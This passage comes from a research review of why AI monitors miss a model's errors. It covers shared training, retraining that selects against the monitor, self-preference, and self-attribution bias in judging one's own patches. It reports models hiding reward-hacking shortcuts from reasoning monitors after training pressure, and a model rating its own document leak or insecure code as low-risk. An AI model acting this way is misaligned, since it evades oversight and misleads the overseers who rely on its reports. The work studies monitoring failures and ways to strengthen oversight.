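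The problem is worse if a monitor derives its standard from the work it is checking. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) asked models to read a set of requirements and a program, then write a formal specification, a precise statement that a computer can check the program against. When the program was wrong, the checker still accepted it in a minority of cases. In most of those, the model had written a specification that matched the faulty program, rather than one that was merely too weak. This happened even with structurally simple programs. In such cases the error passes directly from the monitored output to the check, whatever model the monitor uses.

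*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers will share the coding model's errors unless they work from a specification written by people. It cites a study in which such specifications increased developers' adoption of review suggestions by 90.9% relative to a baseline AI reviewer. Adoption shows that developers found the suggestions useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. The specification also has to be clear enough to expose a mistake, or it won't protect against it.

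The same essay cites *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) as evidence of shared bias. That study found that tests written by language models reflect the kinds of mistakes models make and often miss bugs in programs written by people. This is less worrying for a monitor that checks only model-written code, since the tests target model-like mistakes. The tests may still miss many of those mistakes, but comparing human and model bugs cannot show how many.

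Feedback can create shared blind spots in a similar way. After pretraining, developers often train models on human ratings, or on scores from a reward model, which predicts the raters' preferences. If the raters tend to reward a confident summary without checking whether the work is complete, the monitored model may learn to write such summaries and the monitor may learn to accept them. Popov and Littlewood's result on shared test suites supports this reasoning, because two programs given the same tests keep the same untested faults.

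The evidence for language models is thinner. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between capability and similarity among models trained to follow instructions, which could come from similar feedback. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data for some of their models, models from the same pretraining run were still more alike than models from separate runs, by about as much as before. This shows that the effect of ancestry does not depend on one set of safety data, but it does not measure how much sharing that data makes two models alike.

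### Selection against the monitor

The last cause is retraining a model on the failures its monitor catches, which can raise the monitor's conditional miss rate even if the two models are nothing alike. Suppose a model produces 1,000 failures, and its monitor catches 900 and misses 100. The developers retrain the model on the 900 they can see and remove 90% of them, leaving 90 visible failures and the same 100 hidden ones. The monitor's conditional miss rate has risen from 10% to 100 out of 190, or 53%, although nobody has changed the monitor.

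In general, if the monitor originally misses a fraction m of failures and the developers remove a fraction r of those it catches, the new conditional miss rate is

m / [m + (1 − m)(1 − r)].

If a monitor originally misses 10% of failures, removing 99% of the failures it catches would raise its miss rate to 92%. Developers could then no longer use the original miss rate to estimate how many failures remain.

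Training can have a worse effect if it teaches the model to fail in ways the monitor does not detect. Suppose that 30 of the 810 failures the developers thought they had removed still occur, but the monitor no longer detects them. The monitor now flags 90 failures and misses 130, so undetected failures have risen by 30% while alarms have fallen by 90%.

Choosing between finished models can have the same effect. For example, a monitor might flag 180 of one model's 200 failures but only 60 of another's 150. A developer who picks the model with fewer flags would then get 90 undetected failures instead of 20.

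*CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, reports that adding a monitor of agents' written reasoning to the training reward made the agents more capable and better behaved when the optimization was light. But Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Afterward, the model mentioned its shortcuts less often, although its solutions showed more signs of them.

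Developers can also expose a model's written reasoning to the reward function by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning this way, and that the error also affected two earlier models. OpenAI made a comparable error and argued that it had not damaged its ability to monitor its models. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Exposing reasoning to a reward therefore does not always hide failures, and the effect probably depends on what the reward favors and how strongly training pursues it.

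### Why the causes are hard to separate

When developers remove the failures a monitor catches and leave the rest, the monitor misses a larger share of the failures that remain. This effect follows from arithmetic, but most of the evidence for the other causes of shared blind spots is correlational. Models from the same company tend to make more similar errors, but they may share training text, a base model, raters and engineers, so it is hard to tell which of these is responsible. Replacing a monitor with one from another company changes all of them at once, and usually changes the monitor's skill too.

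A better experiment would compare two monitors that are equally good at catching failures overall but differ in whether they share one particular feature with the monitored model. The difference in their conditional miss rates would then show how much that feature matters. Goel and colleagues point out that this requires a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which they call an open problem. For example, researchers could remove a subject from a monitor's training text, but the monitor would then know less about it. If the monitor missed more failures, or different ones, it would be hard to tell whether the lower similarity or the lost knowledge was the cause.

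The experiments by Chang and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues come closest to isolating the causes of shared failures, because they change data or ancestry while keeping much else fixed. Pretraining a new model on the same data is one way to make it fail differently without deliberately removing knowledge. But this is an expensive way to build a monitor, and in Chang's experiments the failure rates of separate runs still had a correlation of 0.811. Neither study used the models as monitors, so it is unknown how many additional failures a monitor from a separate run would catch.

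## Models checking answers from themselves, their relatives and other families

Experiments in which models judge one another's answers measure shared blind spots more directly. They suggest that models usually miss more of their own errors than of other models' errors, even when the prompt doesn't identify the author. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with questions about medical images, in which all six small models showed this pattern. The evidence on stronger models is less clear, partly because their errors are harder for every monitor to catch.

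### Separating shared errors from subtle ones

If a monitor passes 85% of its own answers but only 70% of another model's, it may simply have answered more questions correctly than the other model did. Comparing pass rates on wrong answers alone rules out this explanation. Every pass is then a miss, so the monitor's pass rate on each model's wrong answers is its conditional miss rate for that model.

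Even then, a monitor may miss more of its own errors for reasons unrelated to who made them. Some monitors pass almost everything, and some models make subtler errors than others. To separate these effects, several monitors have to judge the same errors from several models. The table gives an invented example.

| Monitor | Share of A's errors missed | Share of B's errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% |
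| Model B | 70% | 28% |

Model A misses 40% of its own errors and 10% of B's, while B misses 70% of A's errors and 28% of its own. These rates can be explained without assuming that A has a blind spot for its own work, if A's errors are subtler and B is the more lenient monitor. For each monitor, the odds of a miss (the probability of a miss divided by the probability of a catch) are six times as high for A's errors as for B's. If B missed 50% of its own errors instead of 28%, these two differences would no longer be enough to explain all four rates.

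A regression extends the same reasoning to more models:

log[p / (1 − p)] = monitor's leniency + subtlety of the author's errors + own-error effect.

Here p is the probability of a miss, and the last term applies only when the monitor made the error itself. Researchers usually report this term as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a miss rise when a monitor judges its own error.

### Six models judging medical images

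*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this design with six small open-weight models and five sets of questions about medical images. The models gave 20,394 wrong answers. Each model then judged all of them in a fresh context, without being told which model had written each one, for a total of 122,364 judgments.

All six models had a clear own-error effect, with odds ratios ranging from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. If a monitor would miss 60% of comparable errors by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it misses 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means it misses 93%. The regression allows for differences between questions, so these ratios compare errors on the same question. The gap in overall miss rates is usually smaller.

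The models might also pass their own answers more often, whether right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. After adjustment for the other effects, models passed their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, on average. The gap for correct answers was 10.5 points, so more than half of the 17.6-point gap was not specific to errors. The remaining 7.1 points were statistically significant, but the average would fall to 3.3 points without one model, Gemma-4-E4B.

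A model can behave this way without recognizing its own writing. If it judges an answer by working out what it would say itself, it will tend to pass answers like its own, both right and wrong. The experiment offers some support for this, because when the models answered questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. Jin and colleagues leave the mechanism open, since a familiar style could also lead a monitor to miss the error.

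Models missed about seven in ten errors when checking their own answers, but medical images seem especially difficult. In a separate comparison of five models, miss rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The frontier models of 2026 are far more capable than the six in the main experiment, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

### Self, same-family and cross-family checking

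*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) covered more models and tasks, testing 37 models from seven families on nine tasks, including Sudoku, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and factual questions. The main comparison used 21 post-trained models. Each judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

They measured the benefit with a quantity called verifier gain. Suppose a developer keeps asking a model for new answers until the monitor passes one. If there is no limit on attempts, the final accuracy equals the monitor's precision, the share of passed answers that are correct. The gain is the improvement over the model's own accuracy A:

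gain = At / [At + (1 − A)f] − A.

Here t is the share of correct answers that the monitor passes, and f is its miss rate, the share of wrong answers it passes. If a model is right 60% of the time and its monitor passes 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, precision is 69% and the gain is 9 points. Cutting the miss rate to 30% raises precision to 82% and the gain to 22 points. In trials with 144 pairs drawn from 12 models, this formula predicted the actual improvement better when the monitored model had ten attempts than when it had three.

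Models gained least from checking their own answers and usually gained most when a model from another family checked them. In the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, self-checking gave almost no gain. Models that were better at solving the tasks missed a larger share of their own and their relatives' errors, but a slightly smaller share of other families' errors. Similarly, training two generations of Qwen models to reason raised their miss rates on their own errors but made them more useful as monitors of other families.

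One explanation is that reasoning models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. The errors left in a model's answer are then the ones its own checking missed, so a second check of the same kind will catch few of them. The measured miss rate rises even though the monitor's judgment is no worse, as it does when developers retrain a model on the failures its monitor flags.

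The researchers also tested whether similarity between two models predicts how well one checks the other. For 12 models, they converted each solution into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how closely the two models' vectors matched. Monitors missed more errors when the solutions were more similar, both within and between families. Between families, the gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend. A second measure, based on the probability the monitor assigned to the other model's text, gave the same results for miss rates and for gains between families.

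However, the comparison does not adjust for how subtle each model's errors are. A strong model checking itself is tested only on a strong model's errors, while its cross-family average includes obvious mistakes by weak models. That alone could make self-checking look worse. Similarity may also partly reflect capability, because two strong models are likely to write similar solutions. But the study may also understate the advantage of an unrelated monitor. Its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so some pairs it counts as cross-family share an ancestor.

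The benefit of checking also depended on the task, and was greatest in mathematics and logic puzzles. A monitor can check a finished Sudoku just by looking for repeated numbers, but to check a factual answer it needs much the same knowledge as the model that gave it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) likewise found that self-checking helped several models considerably on the science questions of ARC-Challenge but was unstable elsewhere.

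### Frontier mathematics

Subtle errors can easily be mistaken for shared ones, as an experiment with stronger models shows. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong. The same three models then judged every step. The published scores imply that GPT-5 and Gemini each missed about 21% of the wrong steps and Claude about 56%.

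Gemini missed a larger share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. GPT-5 also missed a larger share of Gemini's errors than of its own or Claude's, which suggests that Gemini's errors were harder to detect, rather than that Gemini was especially bad at checking its own work. All three models found errors most easily in the solutions by Claude, the weakest solver, so Claude caught a larger share of its own errors than of the other models' errors.

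Gemini may still miss more of its own errors than their subtlety explains. Pandit and colleagues did not fit a regression that could separate the effect of subtlety from that of Gemini checking its own work. They found that Gemini accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85% in GPT-5's. The medical models showed a similar preference for their own correct answers.

On most problems, the share of its own steps that each model judged correctly was larger than the share it had written correctly. A monitor that approved every step would score exactly the share that was right, so a higher score means the model rejected more wrong steps than right ones. Checking therefore added information even when a model checked itself, but a model can beat this baseline and still miss many of its errors.

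### Errors that a model repeats

One easy way to look for errors is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between its answers as a warning. This fails if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues call such errors self-consistent in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's default answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing.

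Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew larger, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose. Resampling would therefore find a smaller share of a larger model's errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that reasoning makes wrong answers repeat more often, so resampling catches a smaller share of them too. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight answers were correct, from 37% to 14% on average, which left fewer errors to catch.

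Tan and colleagues scored error detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector based on how much the sampled answers differ in meaning scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The gap follows largely from the definition, because a self-consistent error produces no disagreement between samples to detect.

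Methods that don't use resampling also did worse on self-consistent errors. On science questions, asking Llama-3.1-8B whether its answer was true scored 0.76 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. The score of a probe trained on the model's activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so errors that a model repeats are harder to distinguish from correct answers even with access to its activations.

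The researchers then added a second model. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a second probe judges the answer from its activations. The combined score is

score = (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores from the two models' probes and λ is a weight chosen on separate data. Across four models and two datasets, this raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. When the probes had been trained on a different dataset, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

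Most of this improvement may come from using a more capable model rather than simply a different one. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions.

| Second model | Family | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Different | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Different | 0.879 |

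Moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to one with about 70 billion added more than 0.03, while changing the family added about 0.01. Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about claims that two models both judge wrongly. A classifier using both models' activations detected these errors no better than one using a single model's, and an ordinary truth probe did better than either.

Tan and colleagues chose to use a second model because different models' self-consistent errors rarely seemed to overlap. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But this overlap is not the rate at which a checker misses errors, and other models may share more self-consistent errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that most of the wrong answers shared by GPT-4.1 and Claude models on graduate-level science questions were ones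 each model gave repeatedly, although the comparison covered only 46 questions.

### A second opinion from another model

Results from GPT-6.1, a current frontier model, suggest that a different model can catch many more of a model's errors than a second call to the same model. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) gave models a screenshot and an instruction and asked them where to click. A second call to GPT-6.1 caught 17% of its wrong clicks, while a cheaper model caught 61%. The cheaper model also flagged more clicks overall, so some of its advantage may come from disagreeing more often, including when GPT-6.1 was right.

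*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by the same model with reviews by a different one, a comparison missing from paddo's logs of code review. The test used 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Claude in a fresh session. But one review by each model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

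The study gives some support to using two models but does not show why they help. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. The errors were planted, so the results are weak evidence of how well Claude finds mistakes it would make itself. The study is also small, and no raw model output is on record for the Claude reviews.

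### How a model can usefully check its own work

If a monitor shares the monitored model's blind spots, repeating the check adds little unless the new check does something the earlier attempt did not. In the olympiad experiment, a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments by one open-weight model was hardly better than a single judgment. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its score from about 60 to 71 out of 100.

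Jin and colleagues tried asking a narrower question. Their procedure, MirageCheck, reviews answers that the model has already passed. The model first answers the question again without seeing the original answer, then writes a neutral question about the image that would distinguish the two answers. In a fresh context, it answers only that question about the image. In another, it decides which of the two answers the observation supports, without being told which came first. MirageCheck keeps the original answer only if the observation supports it.

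This reduced the average miss rate from 73% to 40%. Judging by the published scores, the model also passed fewer correct answers, 62% instead of 84%, so part of the improvement came from rejecting more answers, both right and wrong. Averaged across right and wrong answers, its accuracy rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%, where guessing would give 50%. When models revised their answers over five rounds using their own verdicts, ordinary checking lowered their accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck it stayed at 41.3%, so the narrower questions prevented the decline but corrected few errors.

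A smaller experiment tested whether the extra information has to be directly relevant to the question. Five small models judged claims about whether a marked region lay to the left or right of an image's center, or above or below it. Without help, they gave a usable and correct verdict 48% of the time. Telling them the coordinate that settled the question raised this only to 57%. When they were given an accurate but irrelevant coordinate instead, the rate was 44%.

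*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested self-checking by much stronger models on reports, spreadsheets, code and other office work. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted every task ten times. Each model then checked its own attempts with access to the source files and tools, but not to the reference answers or grading criteria.

The procedure uses one instance of the model to resolve disagreements between attempts and another to challenge the claims they share. In one example, two attempts report revenue of 100 million from a draft, while a third reports 120 million from the final version. The first instance inspects the version history and finds that 120 million is correct. All three attempts give the amount in dollars, but the second instance checks the source and finds that it is in euros. A third instance weighs the evidence, chooses the best attempt and plans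 any corrections.

The table shows average scores across five benchmarks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with files and tools, but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best attempt according to the grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

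The full procedure improved on a single attempt by 6.2 points with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude. Access to files and tools alone gave about half of the gain from choosing an attempt. The rest came from the procedure and from a library of checks that people had written, so the monitor had guidance that the model lacked while doing the work. These scores measure the quality of the final work, not the share of errors the monitor missed. There was no monitor from another family, so the results don't show whether one would have done better with the same tools.

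On one benchmark of professional tasks, choosing among Claude's attempts raised the score by 6.1 points over the average attempt when they disagreed, but by only 0.6 points when they agreed. Of the claims on which the attempts disagreed, 74% had a correct version, but the most common version was right only 47% of the time. Checking the evidence could therefore find correct answers that a vote would discard.

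Even when all ten attempts gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. Choosing a different attempt cannot fix such an error, but revising the work can. In about 70% of the shared errors that the monitor missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step. Zhang and colleagues then let the model improve its library of checks by studying failures that a grader had marked. On two benchmarks, the new libraries included an instruction not to accept a value just because the monitor's own recalculation matched the other attempts.

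## Why models judge their own work leniently

A lenient monitor has the information it needs to detect a fault and would report it in another model's work, but rates it as less serious when the work is its own or appears to be. By contrast, a monitor that lacks information about a change to a library function will miss the resulting bug whoever wrote the patch.

Researchers can isolate leniency by keeping the work the same and changing only its apparent author. Most studies instead compare a model's ratings of its own work with its ratings of other models' work. Both the text and the author then differ, so a more favorable rating may reflect leniency, a shared mistake or better work.

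### Recognition or familiarity

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng showed language models pairs of unlabeled news summaries and asked which was better. In a separate test, they asked the models to pick out the summary each had written. The models tended to favor their own summaries, which is known as self-preference, and GPT-4 was fairly good at recognizing its own. The researchers then fine-tuned two weaker models to change how well they recognized their own writing. Self-preference rose with recognition, which suggested that recognition was a cause of self-preference.

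Koki Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation the same year: judges like text that is familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token (a word or part of a word) after reading the ones before it. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it writes what it considers likely. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores whoever had written it. Self-preference would then be a special case of a general taste for the familiar, and a monitor could extend it to any model that writes as it does.

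Later work supports parts of both accounts. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried to identify which of them had written a text, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected by chance. When asked only whether a text was their own, most scored below the 90% they could have reached by always answering no. But a model may react differently to its own text without being able to name the author. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models make more confident next-word predictions after reading their own text than after reading another model's, even when all the models had been told to write as a pirate or a scientist.

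Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that leniency was more closely linked to recognition than to perplexity. Nine open-weight models judged whether programs would pass particular tests. On programs they correctly identified as their own, they wrongly passed failures 1.88 times as often as on programs by unrelated models. On their own programs that they did not recognize, the ratio was 0.72. However, judging a program favorably could also lead a model to identify it as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to pick out their own answer chose the one they thought best. Similarly, a judge that has missed the fault in a program may claim the program as its own because it thinks the program is good.

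### How much self-preference survives controls

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it finds the question hard, and not because the answer is its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies with a control for this. Each judge first compares its own inferior answer with a better one. The researchers then replace the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and calculate

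self-preference = P(judge prefers its own inferior answer) − P(judge prefers the other inferior answer).

On a test of general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of being better. Subtracting the control reduced this to 6.8 percentage points. Across all the experiments, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In the news summary tests that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 preferred other models' inferior summaries to its own, although GPT-5, rather than people, judged which summaries were inferior. Some larger models still clearly preferred their own work after the subtraction. For Llama-3.3-70B, 23 points remained on a broad test of academic knowledge.

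The control separates self-preference from uncertainty, but a monitor that passes a wrong answer because it is uncertain has still missed the error. Finding that what looks like self-preference is mostly uncertainty therefore helps a developer choose which remedy to try, but it doesn't show that the monitor is reliable.

Current models still favor their own answers in blind comparisons. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians, then had each model rank all eight unlabeled answers to every question. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed that same answer. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Writing better answers would not by itself produce this gap, because the judges are ranking the same answer. A model may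 instead have its own standard for what a good medical answer contains and apply it both when writing and when judging. Physicians had not finished their own review, so it is unknown whether the models ranked their own answers more or less accurately than the other judges did.

A model that favors its own answers in rankings also does not necessarily pass more bad work as a monitor. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, which suggests that it is a strict scorer. If it blocked everything below a fixed score, it might block more of its own answers than a milder model would. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise found that three agents reviewing 117 research papers differed much more in how harshly they scored overall than in any preference for their own work.

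Several other studies find no general self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a comparison of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favored their own answers and nine favored the other model's. The paper's own analysis found that judges strongly preferred model-written text but had no detectable extra preference for text they had written themselves. If monitors share this preference for model-written text, choosing a monitor from another developer will not remove it.

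### Judges that favor similar models

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges also favor models that resemble them. Without an answer key, nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong, on up to 8,707 questions. The researchers measured similarity with CAPA, using the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

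Part of the correlation arises because accurate models both deserve higher scores and tend to resemble capable judges. A partial correlation removes this part:

r(score, similarity given accuracy) = (r_SM − r_SA r_MA) / √[(1 − r_SA²)(1 − r_MA²)],

where S is the judge's score, M is similarity and A is accuracy. If score and similarity correlated at 0.84, and each correlated with accuracy at 0.80, the partial correlation would be (0.84 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.56. The values that Goel and colleagues obtained ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for three smaller judges, so similarity still predicted scores among equally accurate models.

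A judge can give higher scores to models that resemble it without being lenient. Suppose a judge marks an answer as correct whenever it matches the judge's own, and two models are each right on half of the questions. Each model gives the same right answer as the judge on 40% of the questions. The first also gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 20%, and the second on only 5%. The judge will score the first model at 60% and the second at 45%, although they are equally accurate. The correlation between similarity and scores is a reason for developers to avoid monitors closely related to the model being supervised, but it doesn't show that such a monitor would be lenient about a fault it had noticed.

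### The same action in a different part of the conversation

Khullar and colleagues came closer to isolating leniency by changing how an action appears in the conversation. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three formats. In the baseline, the action appears in a fresh context as part of the user's message. In the same-turn format, the model produces an action and rates it within one response. In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier message before the user asks for a rating. They call a more favorable rating in the last two formats than in the baseline self-attribution bias.

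In the main coding test, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. Running the project's tests showed which patches worked. The ratings' AUROC is the probability that a random working patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same turn, where it rated a patch in the response that produced it. It therefore misordered about 1 pair in 100 in a fresh context and 11 in 100 in the same turn.

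The change came mainly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones. GPT-5 could evidently detect most of these faults, since it distinguished failing patches from working ones almost perfectly in a fresh context. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in all the same formats, so the formats did not impair every model's ratings. Across models, the bias was usually strongest when a model rated its own output, and it often disappeared when the patch came from another model.

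The bias also affected judgments of safety. The researchers planted code comments that led models to write insecure patches, and in one setting self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

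Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who had written a patch had much less effect on its ratings than placing the patch in the model's earlier message. In a fresh context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that labels do bias ratings. Its ten judges rated sets of story elements that models had picked from a fixed list, so writing style could not reveal the source. Ratings averaged about 4.9 out of 7 when the label read "your own selection" and 4.5 when it credited another model, regardless of who had made the selection. That difference is small too, and story elements leave more room for taste than patches do. The two studies may therefore be measuring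 a similar weak effect of labels. Only Khullar and colleagues tested conversational position, which had a much stronger effect.

It is unclear why position matters so much. A model trained to act as a consistent agent may tend to stand by what it has just done, but that would not fully explain why the bias is weaker when the earlier message contains another model's patch. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found evidence that models can check their activations to tell whether they intended a piece of text in their own turn. A monitor might therefore stand by a patch only if it matches what it would have written, but neither study tested this.

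More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its own code and found no consistent change. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some models but seemed to increase it in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on an instruction-following test.

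These experiments used short, simple conversations, and few contained extreme misbehavior that arose naturally. When models rated the harmfulness of prepared essays, only three of the ten rated them more favorably on average when the essays were presented as their own, and Gemma 3 rated them 2.4 points more harshly. It is unknown how strong the bias would be in an agent that has worked for hours and retains only a summary of its earlier steps.

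### Own errors in a fresh context

If models were lenient because they generally prefer their own work, the leniency should persist in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues found little sign of this in their cross-model comparison. Without the conversational cue, models rated their own patches about as strictly as other models' patches, after allowing for differences in quality. But Jin and colleagues found that small models, also judging in a fresh context and without knowing the author, passed far more of their own errors on medical images than comparable errors by others.

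The coding experiment by Pombal and colleagues suggests how both results can be true. Twelve models read programs and judged, for each of 5,685 tests, whether a program would pass. GPT-5's programs failed 337 of the tests, and GPT-5 wrongly judged that they would pass 128 of these (38%). For programs by other developers' models, it made this mistake on an average of 1.9% of failed tests. GPT-5 was therefore about 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own programs as in theirs.

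This large difference would hardly show in GPT-5's average ratings. The 128 wrong verdicts are 2.3% of its 5,685 verdicts on its own programs, so even if each one had raised a rating from 0 to 10, the average would have risen by only 0.23 points. A comparison of average ratings can therefore show almost no leniency even when a monitor misses more than a third of its own failures.

GPT-5 may also have missed these failures because it misread the problem the same way when writing the program and when judging it, which would have little to do with leniency. Differences in difficulty don't fully explain the gap, because among 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, GPT-5 still approved its own failing programs 5.5 times as often as Claude's. However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5 is most likely to overlook the reason its own program failed.

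The most plausible reading is that a model's misconceptions persist in any context, while leniency toward faults it can recognize appears mainly when the conversation presents the work as the model's own. In the study by Khullar and colleagues, GPT-5 could recognize nearly all the failing patches when it saw them in a fresh context. The patches were therefore well suited to revealing leniency but could reveal little about persistent misconceptions.

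### Moving the review to a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action into a new context before asking for a rating. A follow-up question in the same conversation is easy to build and can reuse computation the agent has already done, but in their coding test, a new context avoided the loss in AUROC entirely. The benefit was less clear in a test of ordinary review.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 30 pieces with planted errors that Song later used to compare it with GPT-5.4. In a fresh session, Claude saw only the finished piece. In the original session, it could also see how the piece had come about. The table shows the share of errors it found and the F1 score, which combines this share (recall) with the share of its reports that were correct (precision):

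F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Review | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, twice | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 23.8% |

The fresh session did better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over both, but the advantage over a single review lost its significance after Song excluded one of the three single-review runs because its records could not be verified. Claude had not made the planted errors and may have had no reason to defend them, so a fresh context could still help against self-attribution bias.

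Song also cites a 2026 study by Tsui that is a better test of whether position matters because it used identical errors. Fourteen open-weight models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from outside. Tsui put this blind spot at 64.5% on average. None of the models was a reasoning model, so the figure may differ for current monitors.

### Hiding the author and rewriting the text

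Hiding the author's name from the judges does little to reduce the self-preference that Ansari and colleagues measured. On a subset of 200 questions, self-preference fell only slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, when the judges were told who had written each answer. The researchers also removed the list of grading criteria, in case it rewarded a particular style, and the preference stayed about the same (1.26 places on 100 questions). Most of the preference must therefore come from the answers' style, content or both.

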